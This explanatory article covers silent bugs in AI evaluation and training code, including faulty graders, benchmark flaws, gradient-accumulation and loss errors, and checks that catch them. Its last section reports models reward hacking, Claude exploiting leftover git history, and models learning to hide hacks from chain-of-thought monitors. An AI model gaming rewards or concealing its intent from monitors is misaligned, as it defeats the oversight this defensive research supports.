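# Catching bugs in AI training metrics and evaluation code before decisions depend on them

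## How can a score be wrong when nothing has crashed?

An evaluation is a test in which software gives an AI model a set of tasks, grades its output and reports a score, most often the percentage of tasks it passed. Developers also watch other numbers during training. Important decisions depend on both. Engineers continue the training run whose curve looks better and stop the other. A safety team compares a score with a threshold above which the company has promised extra safeguards. Executives decide whether to release a model based partly on its results.

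Ordinary software computes all of these numbers, and it has bugs. Many bugs stop the program with an error message, so somebody notices and fixes them. Others are harder to notice because the program finishes and prints a wrong number that looks normal.

During training, the two main numbers are loss and reward. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or a piece of one) that came next: L = −(1/N) Σ log p. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt (an episode) a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Teams compute validation loss on held-back text only to watch progress, so a mistake in it misleads the people who read it. A mistake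 in the reward also changes the model, because the model learns whatever earns reward.

### From task to decision

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two layers of software around a model. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that let the model act as an agent, working through many steps instead of answering once. The evaluation harness hands out tasks, saves each attempt as a transcript with every message, tool call and result, grades the result and adds up the scores. The grader, which decides whether the output passes, may be code, another model or a person.

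A score can go wrong at the first step, the prompt, which may leave out something that the grader checks. Auditors of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests looked for it in one particular place, so an agent could write a perfect script and still fail. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had several tasks that asked the agent to reach a stated score, although the grader required it to beat that score. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

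The scaffold around a model can also make its score wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on hundreds of agent logs and on cases from other evaluators. In some of the work it collects, tool errors accounted for more than half of all failed tasks, and adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by more than 10%. The harness records these failures the same way it records failures of skill. Leftover files can inflate a score. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history left by earlier attempts.

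A grader can mark a correct output wrong because it comes in a form that nobody planned for. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a case in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Graders can also be too strict about content. One on the benchmark CORE-Bench rejected "96.12" because the answer key held "96.124991…".

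Once every attempt has a grade, the harness combines the grades, and here the fault may sit in a single term of a formula. METR summarises a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) at which the model succeeds half the time. For each model it fits the curve

success rate = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that make the observed results most likely. But until 3 March 2026 the code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which flattened every curve. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve that still fits those passes drops to 50% only at a longer task length, so the horizon comes out too long. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models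 by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and moved earlier models less. The inflated figures were already public.

Errors can also enter when somebody charts the scores. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar labelled 69.1% at the same height as one labelled 30.8%, and a bar labelled 52.8% that was taller than both. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) also describes a chart on deception in which the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. The mistakes were visible because the bars were labelled with their values. Futurism's *Off the Charts* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "mega chart screwup" and that the company corrected the charts in its blog post, though the livestream still has the originals.

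The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Kirgis and colleagues describe the chain of inferences behind that decision as running from score to capability, from capability to usefulness, and from usefulness to safe deployment. A correct score can still mislead if the person deciding forgets the conditions under which it was measured. Cybersecurity agents, for instance, keep succeeding more often as evaluators let them use more tokens, across several orders of magnitude, so a model that stays under a safety threshold on a small budget might cross it on a large one.

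### Bugs and poor measures

Problems on that route can be bugs or poor measures. A bug means that the code does not compute what its programmers intended, as with METR's stray penalty. With a poor measure, the code works as intended but computes the wrong quantity for the question. For example, the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, may have run flawlessly even though half of the passing solutions would not satisfy the maintainers of the projects concerned.

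Even when the code works as designed, a poor measure can distort a score as much as a bug can. METR tried several other reasonable curves instead of the logistic one, and for recent models some of them lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, a bigger change than the bug had caused. In another experiment, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This should have lengthened the horizon, but it fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without the odd failures on short tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply.

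Zhu and colleagues instead distinguish between outcome validity and task validity. A test has outcome validity if a pass shows that the agent completed the task, and task validity if only an agent with the target skill can complete it. The airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, fall short on task validity. Some customer requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise and reject them. A null agent, which returns an empty answer, also leaves the ticket unchanged. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

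This distinction affects which check to use. If a second team wrote the τ-bench grader from the same description, their version would presumably also give 38%. Rewriting METR's code from a description of the method would probably have exposed the penalty, since nobody would have included that term in the description.

### What grading errors do to a score

Suppose that a model truly succeeds on a proportion p of its attempts. The grader wrongly accepts a proportion a of the bad outputs (false passes) and wrongly rejects a proportion b of the good ones (false fails). Recorded passes then come from two places. Good outputs that survive grading contribute p(1−b), and bad outputs that slip through contribute (1−p)a. So

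observed score = p(1−b) + (1−p)a = a + p(1−a−b).

Suppose Model X has a true success rate of 50%, Model Y has a true success rate of 60%, and the grader has a = 5% and b = 20%.

| Model | True rate | a | b | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 5% | 20% | 42.5% |
| Y | 60% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Y, in an answer format the grader handles badly | 60% | 5% | 35% | 41% |

If both models have the same error rates, the 10-point gap between them shrinks to 7.5 points, because every difference between models is multiplied by 1−a−b, but their order stays the same. The order reverses if Y's false fail rate, b, rises above 32.5%. For example, if the way Y writes its answers raises b to 35%, Y scores 41% and appears to be the weaker model. A larger benchmark would not correct this, because more attempts only narrow the error bars around 41%. If the benchmark measured a dangerous skill and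 a score of 45% triggered extra safeguards, they would not be applied to Y.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the same relation for graders that are themselves language models. They use the medical terms sensitivity, which is 1−b, and specificity, which is 1−a. The score is too high when the true rate lies below a/(a+b) and too low when it lies above. With the grader in the table that point is 20%, so it understates any model of middling ability or better. Lee and colleagues also recommend running the formula backwards,

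p = (observed score − a) / (1−a−b),

a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. To use it, a team has to estimate a and b from a sample of outputs that people have graded as well.

However, the estimates must fit the model being scored. Someone who measured b = 20% on Model X and reused it for Model Y would correct Y's 41% to 48%. Y would still rank below X, now by 2 points instead of 1.5. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judge models put it about 12 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading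 Gemma's answers. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

Fiedler chose biology to show a severe failure. On the mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied, the raw scores were off by only 4 or 5 points, but that was still enough to make one model look like the winner.

### The chance of meeting a fault in a sample

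People find many of these faults by looking at individual attempts, which raises the matter of how many to look at. If a fault affects a proportion f of attempts, one random attempt misses it with probability 1−f, and n independent ones all miss it with probability (1−f)^n. The chance that the sample includes at least one case is therefore

1 − (1−f)^n.

If a fault affects 5% of attempts, 20 random samples have a 64% chance of including at least one affected attempt, and 59 samples have a 95% chance. If the fault affects 1% of attempts, a 95% chance takes 299 samples. In general, it takes about 3/f samples, where f is the fraction of attempts affected.

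It is better to sample where the fault is likely to be. For Model X in the table, half the attempts are good and the grader rejects a fifth of those, so false fails make up 10% of all attempts. They make up 17% of the recorded failures. A sample of twenty attempts from the whole run has an 88% chance of including at least one false fail, compared with 98% for twenty drawn from the recorded failures. The formula covers only whether a faulty case lands in the sample, and the reader still has to recognise it.

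### Why welcome results escape checking

People are more likely to look for a bug when a result surprises them. In 2013, the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman learned that a paper he had co-authored five years earlier had the wrong sign on one variable. An undergraduate found the error while trying to replicate the work. "The results seemed perfectly reasonable," Gelman told the journalist Regina Nuzzo. He said most coding errors give ridiculous results, which send the analyst back to search. Nuzzo's article *Fooling Ourselves* (2015) presents evidence that researchers in general check unexpected results more closely. Researchers who sat in on three molecular-biology laboratories found that the scientists blamed the experiment for 88% of the results that contradicted their expectations, and gave expected results little or no scrutiny. An analysis of more than 250 psychology papers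 found that over 90% of the errors large enough to change a result's statistical significance favoured what the researchers had expected.

Such figures cannot show that expectation caused the neglect. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran a randomised test on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants estimated the effect of a teaching programme from a dataset that used the value 99 for missing test scores. Anyone who forgot to remove the 99s found a clear effect where there was none. The false effect was positive for one group, as earlier studies had led them to expect, and negative for the other.

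Among applicants who could run a basic regression, 7.8% spotted the mistake when the result looked right, and about 1.4 percentage points more did when it looked wrong (p ≈ 0.05). This is fairly weak evidence, because the 1.4-point estimate draws on a second comparison that Ferman and Finamor thought of afterwards. The comparison they had specified in advance gave a difference of 1.0 point (p = 0.61). They also describe their extension from expected results to welcome ones as a conjecture. It may be more useful to know that about nine in ten applicants missed the error whether the result looked right or wrong, although the data dictionary explained the code.

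*scicode-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for finding methodological mistakes in scientific Python code, notes that errors such as data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training, tend to inflate performance metrics rather than produce obviously wrong output. A team hoping for a high score is unlikely to question one that is four points too high. Low scores are easier to suspect, and Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is probably broken.

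Physicists use blind analysis, which Edge's *Blind Analysis* describes as settling the whole procedure before anyone looks at the result. Nuzzo reports that Saul Perlmutter's supernova team had a computer shift its data by an amount that stayed hidden until everyone had agreed on the analysis. Anthropic has a simpler rule for its own evaluations, which is that nobody trusts a score until someone has looked into the details and read some of the transcripts.

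## How can a team tell that a training run's loss and reward are computed correctly?

A team can test its loss and reward calculations on small cases where the right answer is known. It needs such cases because nobody knows beforehand what loss a new model should reach, so there is no correct training curve to compare against. *A recipe for training neural networks* (Karpathy, 2019) presents several of these checks in order, and engineers still run them before starting an expensive training run.

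### Checks that take minutes

An untrained language model has not learned which tokens are more likely, so it should give each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V. Its first loss should therefore be about −ln(1/V) = ln V, or 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the first loss is different, its size often helps identify the cause. A first loss of 16.6 suggests that the code uses base-2 logarithms. A value near 5.8 could mean that half the positions are padding (filler that makes all texts equally long) and that the code includes them in the average with zero loss. A value far above ln V usually means that the initial weights are too large, so the model gives high probabilities to arbitrary tokens.

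A library's default settings can also make the initial loss too high. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that runs 18 quick checks on a model. Two families of image models from a widely used library started at two to six times the expected loss because their default initial weights made them overconfident on a ten-class problem.

If a team continues training an existing model, the first loss should match the loss that the model already achieves. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that Amazon found with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The loading code swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices, and no size check failed because the matrices were square. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens. The loss then fell, and the run passed Amazon's tests for stable training,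 which did not check the value of the loss.

The next check is whether the model can memorise one small batch. Karpathy's recipe uses as few as two examples and trains until the loss reaches its lowest possible value. If the loss never gets there, the code has a bug. The lowest value is usually about zero, but it can be higher. If two texts begin with the same word and continue differently, the model can do no better than give each continuation a probability of one half, so the loss at that position cannot fall below 0.69.

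Gwardys measured how much this check catches by putting 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 healthy models that had not been used to develop the tool.

| Check | Inserted bugs caught | False or harmless alarms and real defects on unmodified models |
|---|---|---|
| One training step gives a finite loss | 0% | 0% |
| The loss falls on one batch | 22% | 0% |
| Checks from the older library torchtest | 40% | 24% |
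| Monitoring 100 training steps | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |

A failed single-batch check almost certainly means something is wrong, but a pass is weak evidence that the code is correct, because a large model can memorise a few examples even if the code drops half of each input. Gwardys's version only required the loss to fall by 10% within 100 steps, and Karpathy's stricter rule might catch more bugs. The 78% for torchtest2 probably overstates how well the tool works, because it has at least one check designed for each kind of inserted bug.

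Another of the tool's checks replaces one example in a batch and tests whether the outputs for the others stay the same. It exposed a bug in GCViT, an image model in the popular library timm, whose predictions for one image depended on which other images were in the batch. According to Gwardys, loss and accuracy curves could not have revealed this.

Shuffling the labels tests for the opposite problem, a model that does too well. The inputs then carry no information about the labels, so accuracy on held-back examples should drop to what guessing from the label frequencies would give. Accuracy on the training examples can still rise, because a large network can memorise random labels. For a language model, where each label is the next token, the team should shuffle the tokens before the code builds the labels. The loss on fresh shuffled text can then fall only as far as token frequencies allow.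 If it goes lower, the model probably has access to the token it is supposed to predict.

### The gradient accumulation bug

When a large batch does not fit in a GPU's memory, the software can use gradient accumulation. It processes the batch in parts, adds up the gradients (the direction and size of the change to each weight) and updates the model once. Apart from rounding, this should give the same result as processing the whole batch together. A team can test this by running one batch both ways and comparing the losses.

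Suppose one part of a batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 3.0. The average of the two means is 2.0. But the loss is an average over tokens, so the right figure is (10 × 1.0 + 90 × 3.0) / 100 = 2.8. In general, if a batch has G parts, and part i has mᵢ tokens with a total loss of Sᵢ,

correct loss = ΣSᵢ / Σmᵢ

faulty loss = (1/G) Σ(Sᵢ/mᵢ).

The two formulas give the same result when every part has the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the faulty formula gives too much weight to tokens in short parts. In the example, each token in the short part counts nine times as much as one in the long part. The gradients come from the same formula, so the mistake changes what the model learns as well as the number on the chart.

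Many training libraries were still using the faulty formula in October 2024, when Benjamin Marie showed that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on full batches. Unsloth, which develops a fine-tuning library, reproduced the problem in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). Its developers kept 16 texts per update but varied the number of parts they split them into, and the loss was higher when there were more parts. Adding up the gradients at higher precision made no difference, which was evidence against the popular theory that rounding caused the problem. The curves matched when the developers removed the division by the number of tokens, which showed that this division was the cause.

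The error can raise or lower the loss. In the example above, it lowers the loss from 2.8 to 2.0. Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is higher assumes that every text has the same total loss, so shorter texts have a higher loss per token.

Unsloth credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with first finding the bug in 2021, three years before it became widely known. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed that the bug affected the company's widely used transformers library "as well as many Trainers", and said only that it had been present "for some time". Hugging Face shipped a fix in less than 24 hours. Unsloth's library had the bug too.

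A user had already described the fault clearly to Hugging Face in an earlier report, *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used*. The user gave an example with texts of 11 and 101 tokens, in which each token of the short text got ten times the weight. A maintainer replied that automated tests already ensured that split and unsplit batches gave the same results. Nobody resolved the report, and it went stale. Such a test passes even when the fault is present if all its texts are equally long, so it is only useful with texts of very different lengths.

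The same mistake can occur when several GPUs share a batch, because each GPU has only its own token count. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by a member of Hugging Face's transformers team, shows that an exact correction needs an extra round of communication between the GPUs. In its example, with a small model and batches split in two, the original bug was easy to overlook because the faulty loss curve looked normal by itself and ran close to the correct one. After the fix, the two curves matched to about five decimal places.

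The damage from the bug is hard to estimate because neither company reported how much worse the finished models performed. Unsloth compared the weights of small fine-tuned add-ons and found that the distance from the full-batch version grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of parts increased. Rounding alone produced a distance of 0.0068. The bug could mislead a team that compared a run using accumulation with one that did not, or that fitted a scaling law to a mixture of the two.

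Related bugs appeared after the fix. A user of transformers 4.46.1 asked in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?* why the loss was much bigger with accumulation turned on. Later, mmathew23, a contributor to Unsloth, fixed a bug that scaled the loss down twice for models including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Teams therefore need to repeat the comparison whenever they update a library.

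### Comparing training and inference probabilities

In reinforcement learning, developers usually run the same weights in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the model's attempts quickly, and a training engine then computes how to change the weights. Before any update, both should give each token the same probability.

In practice, the training and inference engines compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the engines use different low-level routines, add numbers in different orders and round differently. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks they use. Small errors also build up over a long answer. If the training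 engine gave every token a probability just 0.1% higher than the inference engine did, the probability of a 5,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 148. The training algorithm would treat this as a real change in the model's behaviour.

The company MiniMax ran into a severe case while training the model described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Its engineers plotted the two probabilities of each token against each other. The points should have formed a diagonal line, but they were scattered, with a correlation somewhere above 0.9, and the mismatch kept the reward from rising. The engineers compared the engines layer by layer and traced most of the error to the output layer, where some internal values were very large. Switching that layer to 32-bit precision raised the correlation above 0.99, and the reward began to rise.

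The correlation was low enough to block training even though it was above 0.9. MiniMax also found that the problem did not occur in smaller models with a more conventional design, so a small trial run might have missed it.

The number format also affects the mismatch between training and inference. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. FP16 rounds more finely, and its mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller. Sometimes the inference engine itself has a bug. *Ekka* (2026) collects 70 reports of silent errors in the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked fine but scored lower on benchmarks.

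### Checking the reward

Because a reward has no equivalent of ln V, a team can test it by writing one obviously good answer and one obviously bad one, running both through the complete reward code, and checking that the good one scores higher.

This would have exposed a bug in OpenAI's work for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Researchers rewarded a model for writing text with positive sentiment, among other tasks, and penalised it for straying too far from natural language. When they reorganised the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluently while making its text as negative as possible.

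A reward curve does little to reveal such a bug, because training raises whatever number the code computes. The curve also rises if the grader rewards text it should ignore, such as the model's chain of thought. Reading a few samples would have revealed the 2019 bug immediately.

Some reward problems only appear during training. MiniMax used a language model to grade open-ended answers and found that it gave longer answers higher scores, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Testing the grader before training often failed to prevent this, so the engineers watched for answers that grew longer without solving more tasks and recalibrated the grader when they saw this happening.

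### Rules learned from healthy runs

Many training errors lie outside the model's own code, where checks on a single batch cannot catch them. One of the best-documented cases occurred in the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. The engineers had split most of the model's layers across GPUs but kept a full copy of some small layers on each one. Those copies should have stayed identical, but a bug in the software that updates the weights limited the size of the gradients on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart.

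The loss looked normal throughout. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Training with Confidence* that the developers found the bug by luck after ten days, while investigating a different one and before anyone had used the model. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on held-out text by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000.

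Their tool, TrainCheck, looks for such faults directly. It first records what happens inside example programs that work correctly, including which functions they call and how the weights change. It then derives rules that always held in these records, along with the conditions under which they apply. One rule is that copies of an unsplit layer must match on all GPUs. Six example programs yield about 3,000 rules, which the researchers cut to the 100 they considered most important. The tool then monitors new runs and raises an alarm when one breaks a rule. It caught the recreated BLOOM bug one training step after it first occurred.

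The researchers tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors that they had reproduced, and it detected 18 of them within one training step. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size for spikes, stalled progress or other anomalies found only two of the errors in total, both cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a miscalculated number of training steps, which ended a run too early, and a fault in the code that saves the model.

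These results depend on having suitable examples to learn from. For the main test, the researchers used official example programs for the software that contained the bugs. When they instead used five tutorial programs picked at random from the relevant frameworks, the detection rate for the same 18 errors averaged 76%.

When TrainCheck learned its rules from similar programs, its false positive rate on 63 programs with no known bugs stayed below 2% with five or six examples and below 5% with two or three. The rate was no higher when the rules came from a different type of program, except that it rose from 0.65% to 2.62% for rules learned from small convolutional networks. However, in one investigation that used rules from a single example program, 48 of 100 alarms were irrelevant. The other 52 pointed to a real bug, one of six previously unknown bugs that TrainCheck helped to find. Developers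 have since fixed three of the six.

Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, though the smallest toy program took 1.6 times as long. Jiang and colleagues used machines with at most eight GPUs, so the slowdown on a frontier run is still uncertain. Most teams seem to rely on the usual curves. In the conference talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) still described the monitoring of AI training as dependent on coarse, noisy signals.

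Hardware faults can also corrupt a run, even when the code is correct. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that these faults could cause brief spikes in the loss or lasting changes to the weights. On models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, they limited the harm by detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step.

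*TrainSDC* (2026) tested a similar approach, which detected 71% of the faults that researchers injected into one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. When a fault altered only ten numbers, the approach detected it just over 40% of the time.

### What a healthy loss curve cannot show

The loss falls when a model gets better at predicting the labels it receives. A smooth loss curve does not show whether those labels are right, whether the software updates every weight properly, or whether the saved file contains the model the team trained.

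In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues at Amazon tested 13 combinations of recently released models and training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the checks for stable training. Those checks found 21 problems before any other method did, but only one of the 21 was silent.

Several of the silent faults would have been very hard to guess from a chart. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the code left the end-of-reply token out of the loss, so the model never learned when to stop. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some weights received eight times the correct gradient when the engineers split the model across eight GPUs. In another run, the loss looked normal even though the weights were in a format too coarse to record small updates, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same.

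Wen and colleagues found most of these faults by testing each part of training separately. Before loading a model, they fill every weight with an invalid value, so any weight the loading code skips is obvious. They also run one training step with a learning rate of zero and save the result, which should be identical to the original model. After stopping and resuming a run, they check that its internal state is unchanged. With GLM-5.3-Flash, resuming changed the loss by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.

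To check the gradients, they compare one training step with the same step in a separate implementation of the model, usually the one published with it. They argue that comparing two runs of the same framework can miss a bug in code that both runs share. Rules learned from earlier runs have the same weakness, particularly when a framework has only just added support for a model.

Because of rounding, the two implementations never agree exactly, so the team has to decide how large a difference to accept. Amazon's limit is four times the normal numerical noise. Among the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, healthy ones stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, while those that failed because of a known defect started at 4.35. The gap is narrow, and another model might need a different limit. The method also requires a trustworthy implementation to compare against. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not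 have one in the software versions that Amazon tested, so Amazon could not pass or fail the model's layers.

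## How were reward graders found reading text they were meant to ignore?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Safety teams read this chain of thought for signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut the designers did not intend. In 2025, OpenAI found that advanced models often stated such plans openly, even writing "Let's hack". Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that having another model read the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It worked even when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini, a stronger model.

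Developers try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward because training could otherwise remove evidence of misbehavior from it. Suppose a model passes a coding task by editing the tests, and its reasoning mentions the edit. If the grader reads this and lowers the reward, the model can get a higher reward next time by leaving the tests alone or, if the grader can't detect the edit any other way, by not mentioning it. OpenAI found that models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving when their reasoning is under strong direct supervision.

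*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress on its own. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions during training. If that is a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning,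 mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks, although this evidence compares only two runs, and the affected one was small.

Google's faulty run was not part of any production model, so no release depended on it. Google later analyzed the run to estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought. The passage Cheng quotes starts from that analysis and does not explain how anyone first noticed the misplaced penalty.

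### How one environment can let the reasoning in

A large reinforcement learning run mixes tasks from many environments, each with its own instructions, tools and grader. Each environment has code that prepares the transcript for the grader, and this code must remove the reasoning. If the programmers of one environment forget this step, the grader receives the reasoning too but still returns an ordinary-looking reward, and the average reward over all environments may barely change.

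Whether the mistake matters depends on the grader. A program that compares one spreadsheet cell with the correct value will give the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. A language model used as a grader might mark down a response for admitting to cheating, even if its instructions mention only the answer.

### Anthropic's two errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected environments covered using graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of STEM tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which learn to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Such a model could well react to the reasoning. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet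 4.6.

Anthropic had already found a much smaller error of the same type in Opus 4.6 but had missed the larger one in that model. The smaller error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training, and Anthropic disclosed it in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) recounts both cases. It was published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent harm from misaligned AI.

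In its account of the larger error, Anthropic does not explain how or when anyone found it. When Anthropic disclosed the error in April 2026, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were already in use, and Mythos Preview was in heavy use inside the company and available to selected customers. The discovery appears to have come after the release of at least the two older models.

Before training, Anthropic checked environments for opportunities to hack the reward and for instructions that did not match the grading, and it fixed many problems. It also monitored episodes during training. In Anthropic's test on realistic reward hacks, a key part of this monitoring detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. But these checks are meant to catch flawed tasks and misbehaving models. An environment can have a sound task and a well-behaved model and still send the grader too much text,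 so the checks would probably have missed the fault even if they had worked perfectly.

Redwood suspects, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure every environment hid the reasoning from graders. It also points to an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, in which graders saw the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether its staff should avoid this. Testing the code might not have helped in that case, since the code may have done what its programmers intended.

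### OpenAI's scan of past runs

In its article on Anthropic, Redwood Research congratulated OpenAI on seemingly keeping the chain of thought out of its rewards, partly because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their bad intentions. OpenAI then discovered that it, like Anthropic, had let the chain of thought into its rewards.

According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and used it to scan earlier runs. The scan found that some graders had received the chain of thought during part of recent models' training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of these models, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes.

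OpenAI had already released the affected models when it ran the scan, but it can protect later models by running the scan before or during training. Frank reasoning from a model is poor evidence that the reward code is correct, because the grader may see the reasoning in too few episodes, or the reasoning may affect its scores too little, to noticeably change what the model writes.

### Reading the grader's exact input

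The most direct check is to read what the grader receives. Engineers save the grader's input just before grading, after all the environment's code has run. Saving the transcript instead would not help, because it is supposed to contain the chain of thought. They then read the saved inputs from a random sample of the run's episodes, looking for text from the chain of thought. The person reading has to know that this text should not be there, because it may otherwise look like useful context for the grader.

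Redwood Research estimates that 100 random samples would probably have exposed the larger Anthropic error. The chance of finding at least one affected case is 1 − (1−f)^n, where f is the fraction of cases affected and n is the number sampled. This formula supports the estimate and shows how quickly the check becomes less likely to catch a fault as faults get rarer.

| Share of episodes affected | Case | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
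|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Claude Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 error | 1% | about 30,000 |

A team can improve these odds by sampling each environment separately. A mistake in an environment's code probably affects every episode from that environment, so reading two inputs from each of 1,000 environments, 2,000 in total, could expose a faulty one that supplied only 0.01% of the episodes. Redwood also suggests focusing some checks on the end of training, where the smaller Opus 4.6 error occurred, because those episodes may influence the finished model more.

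A script could do much of the reading by searching the grader's input for passages from each chain of thought. It would miss summaries and paraphrases of the reasoning, and would raise false alarms when the model repeats its reasoning in the answer, which the grader is allowed to see.

Timing the check is harder because a team may not have a representative set of environments to sample from before the first large run. But even a check done after Opus 4.6 could have protected Mythos Preview.

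### Changing only the reasoning

The other check tests whether the reasoning affects the reward. Redwood Research proposes altering the chain of thought in finished episodes and grading them again. In practice, a team could do this in four steps:

1. Draw a random set of finished episodes and grade each one several times without changing it. This shows how much the reward varies by chance.
2. Replace the chain of thought, and leave every tool call, tool result and final answer exactly as it was.
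3. Send the altered episode through the complete reward code, including the code that prepares the grader's input.
4. Compare the change in reward with the chance variation from the first step.

If the grader is an ordinary program that always gives the same reward for the same input, any change in reward when only the reasoning is altered proves that the reasoning has an effect. If the grader is a language model, its scores vary, so the test needs enough episodes to distinguish an effect from that variation. Suppose its scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of one point when it grades the same episode repeatedly. If the altered reasoning lowers the score by half a point on average, about 32 pairs of scores are enough for the difference to reach twice its standard error. An average effect of 0.01 points would require about 80,000 pairs.

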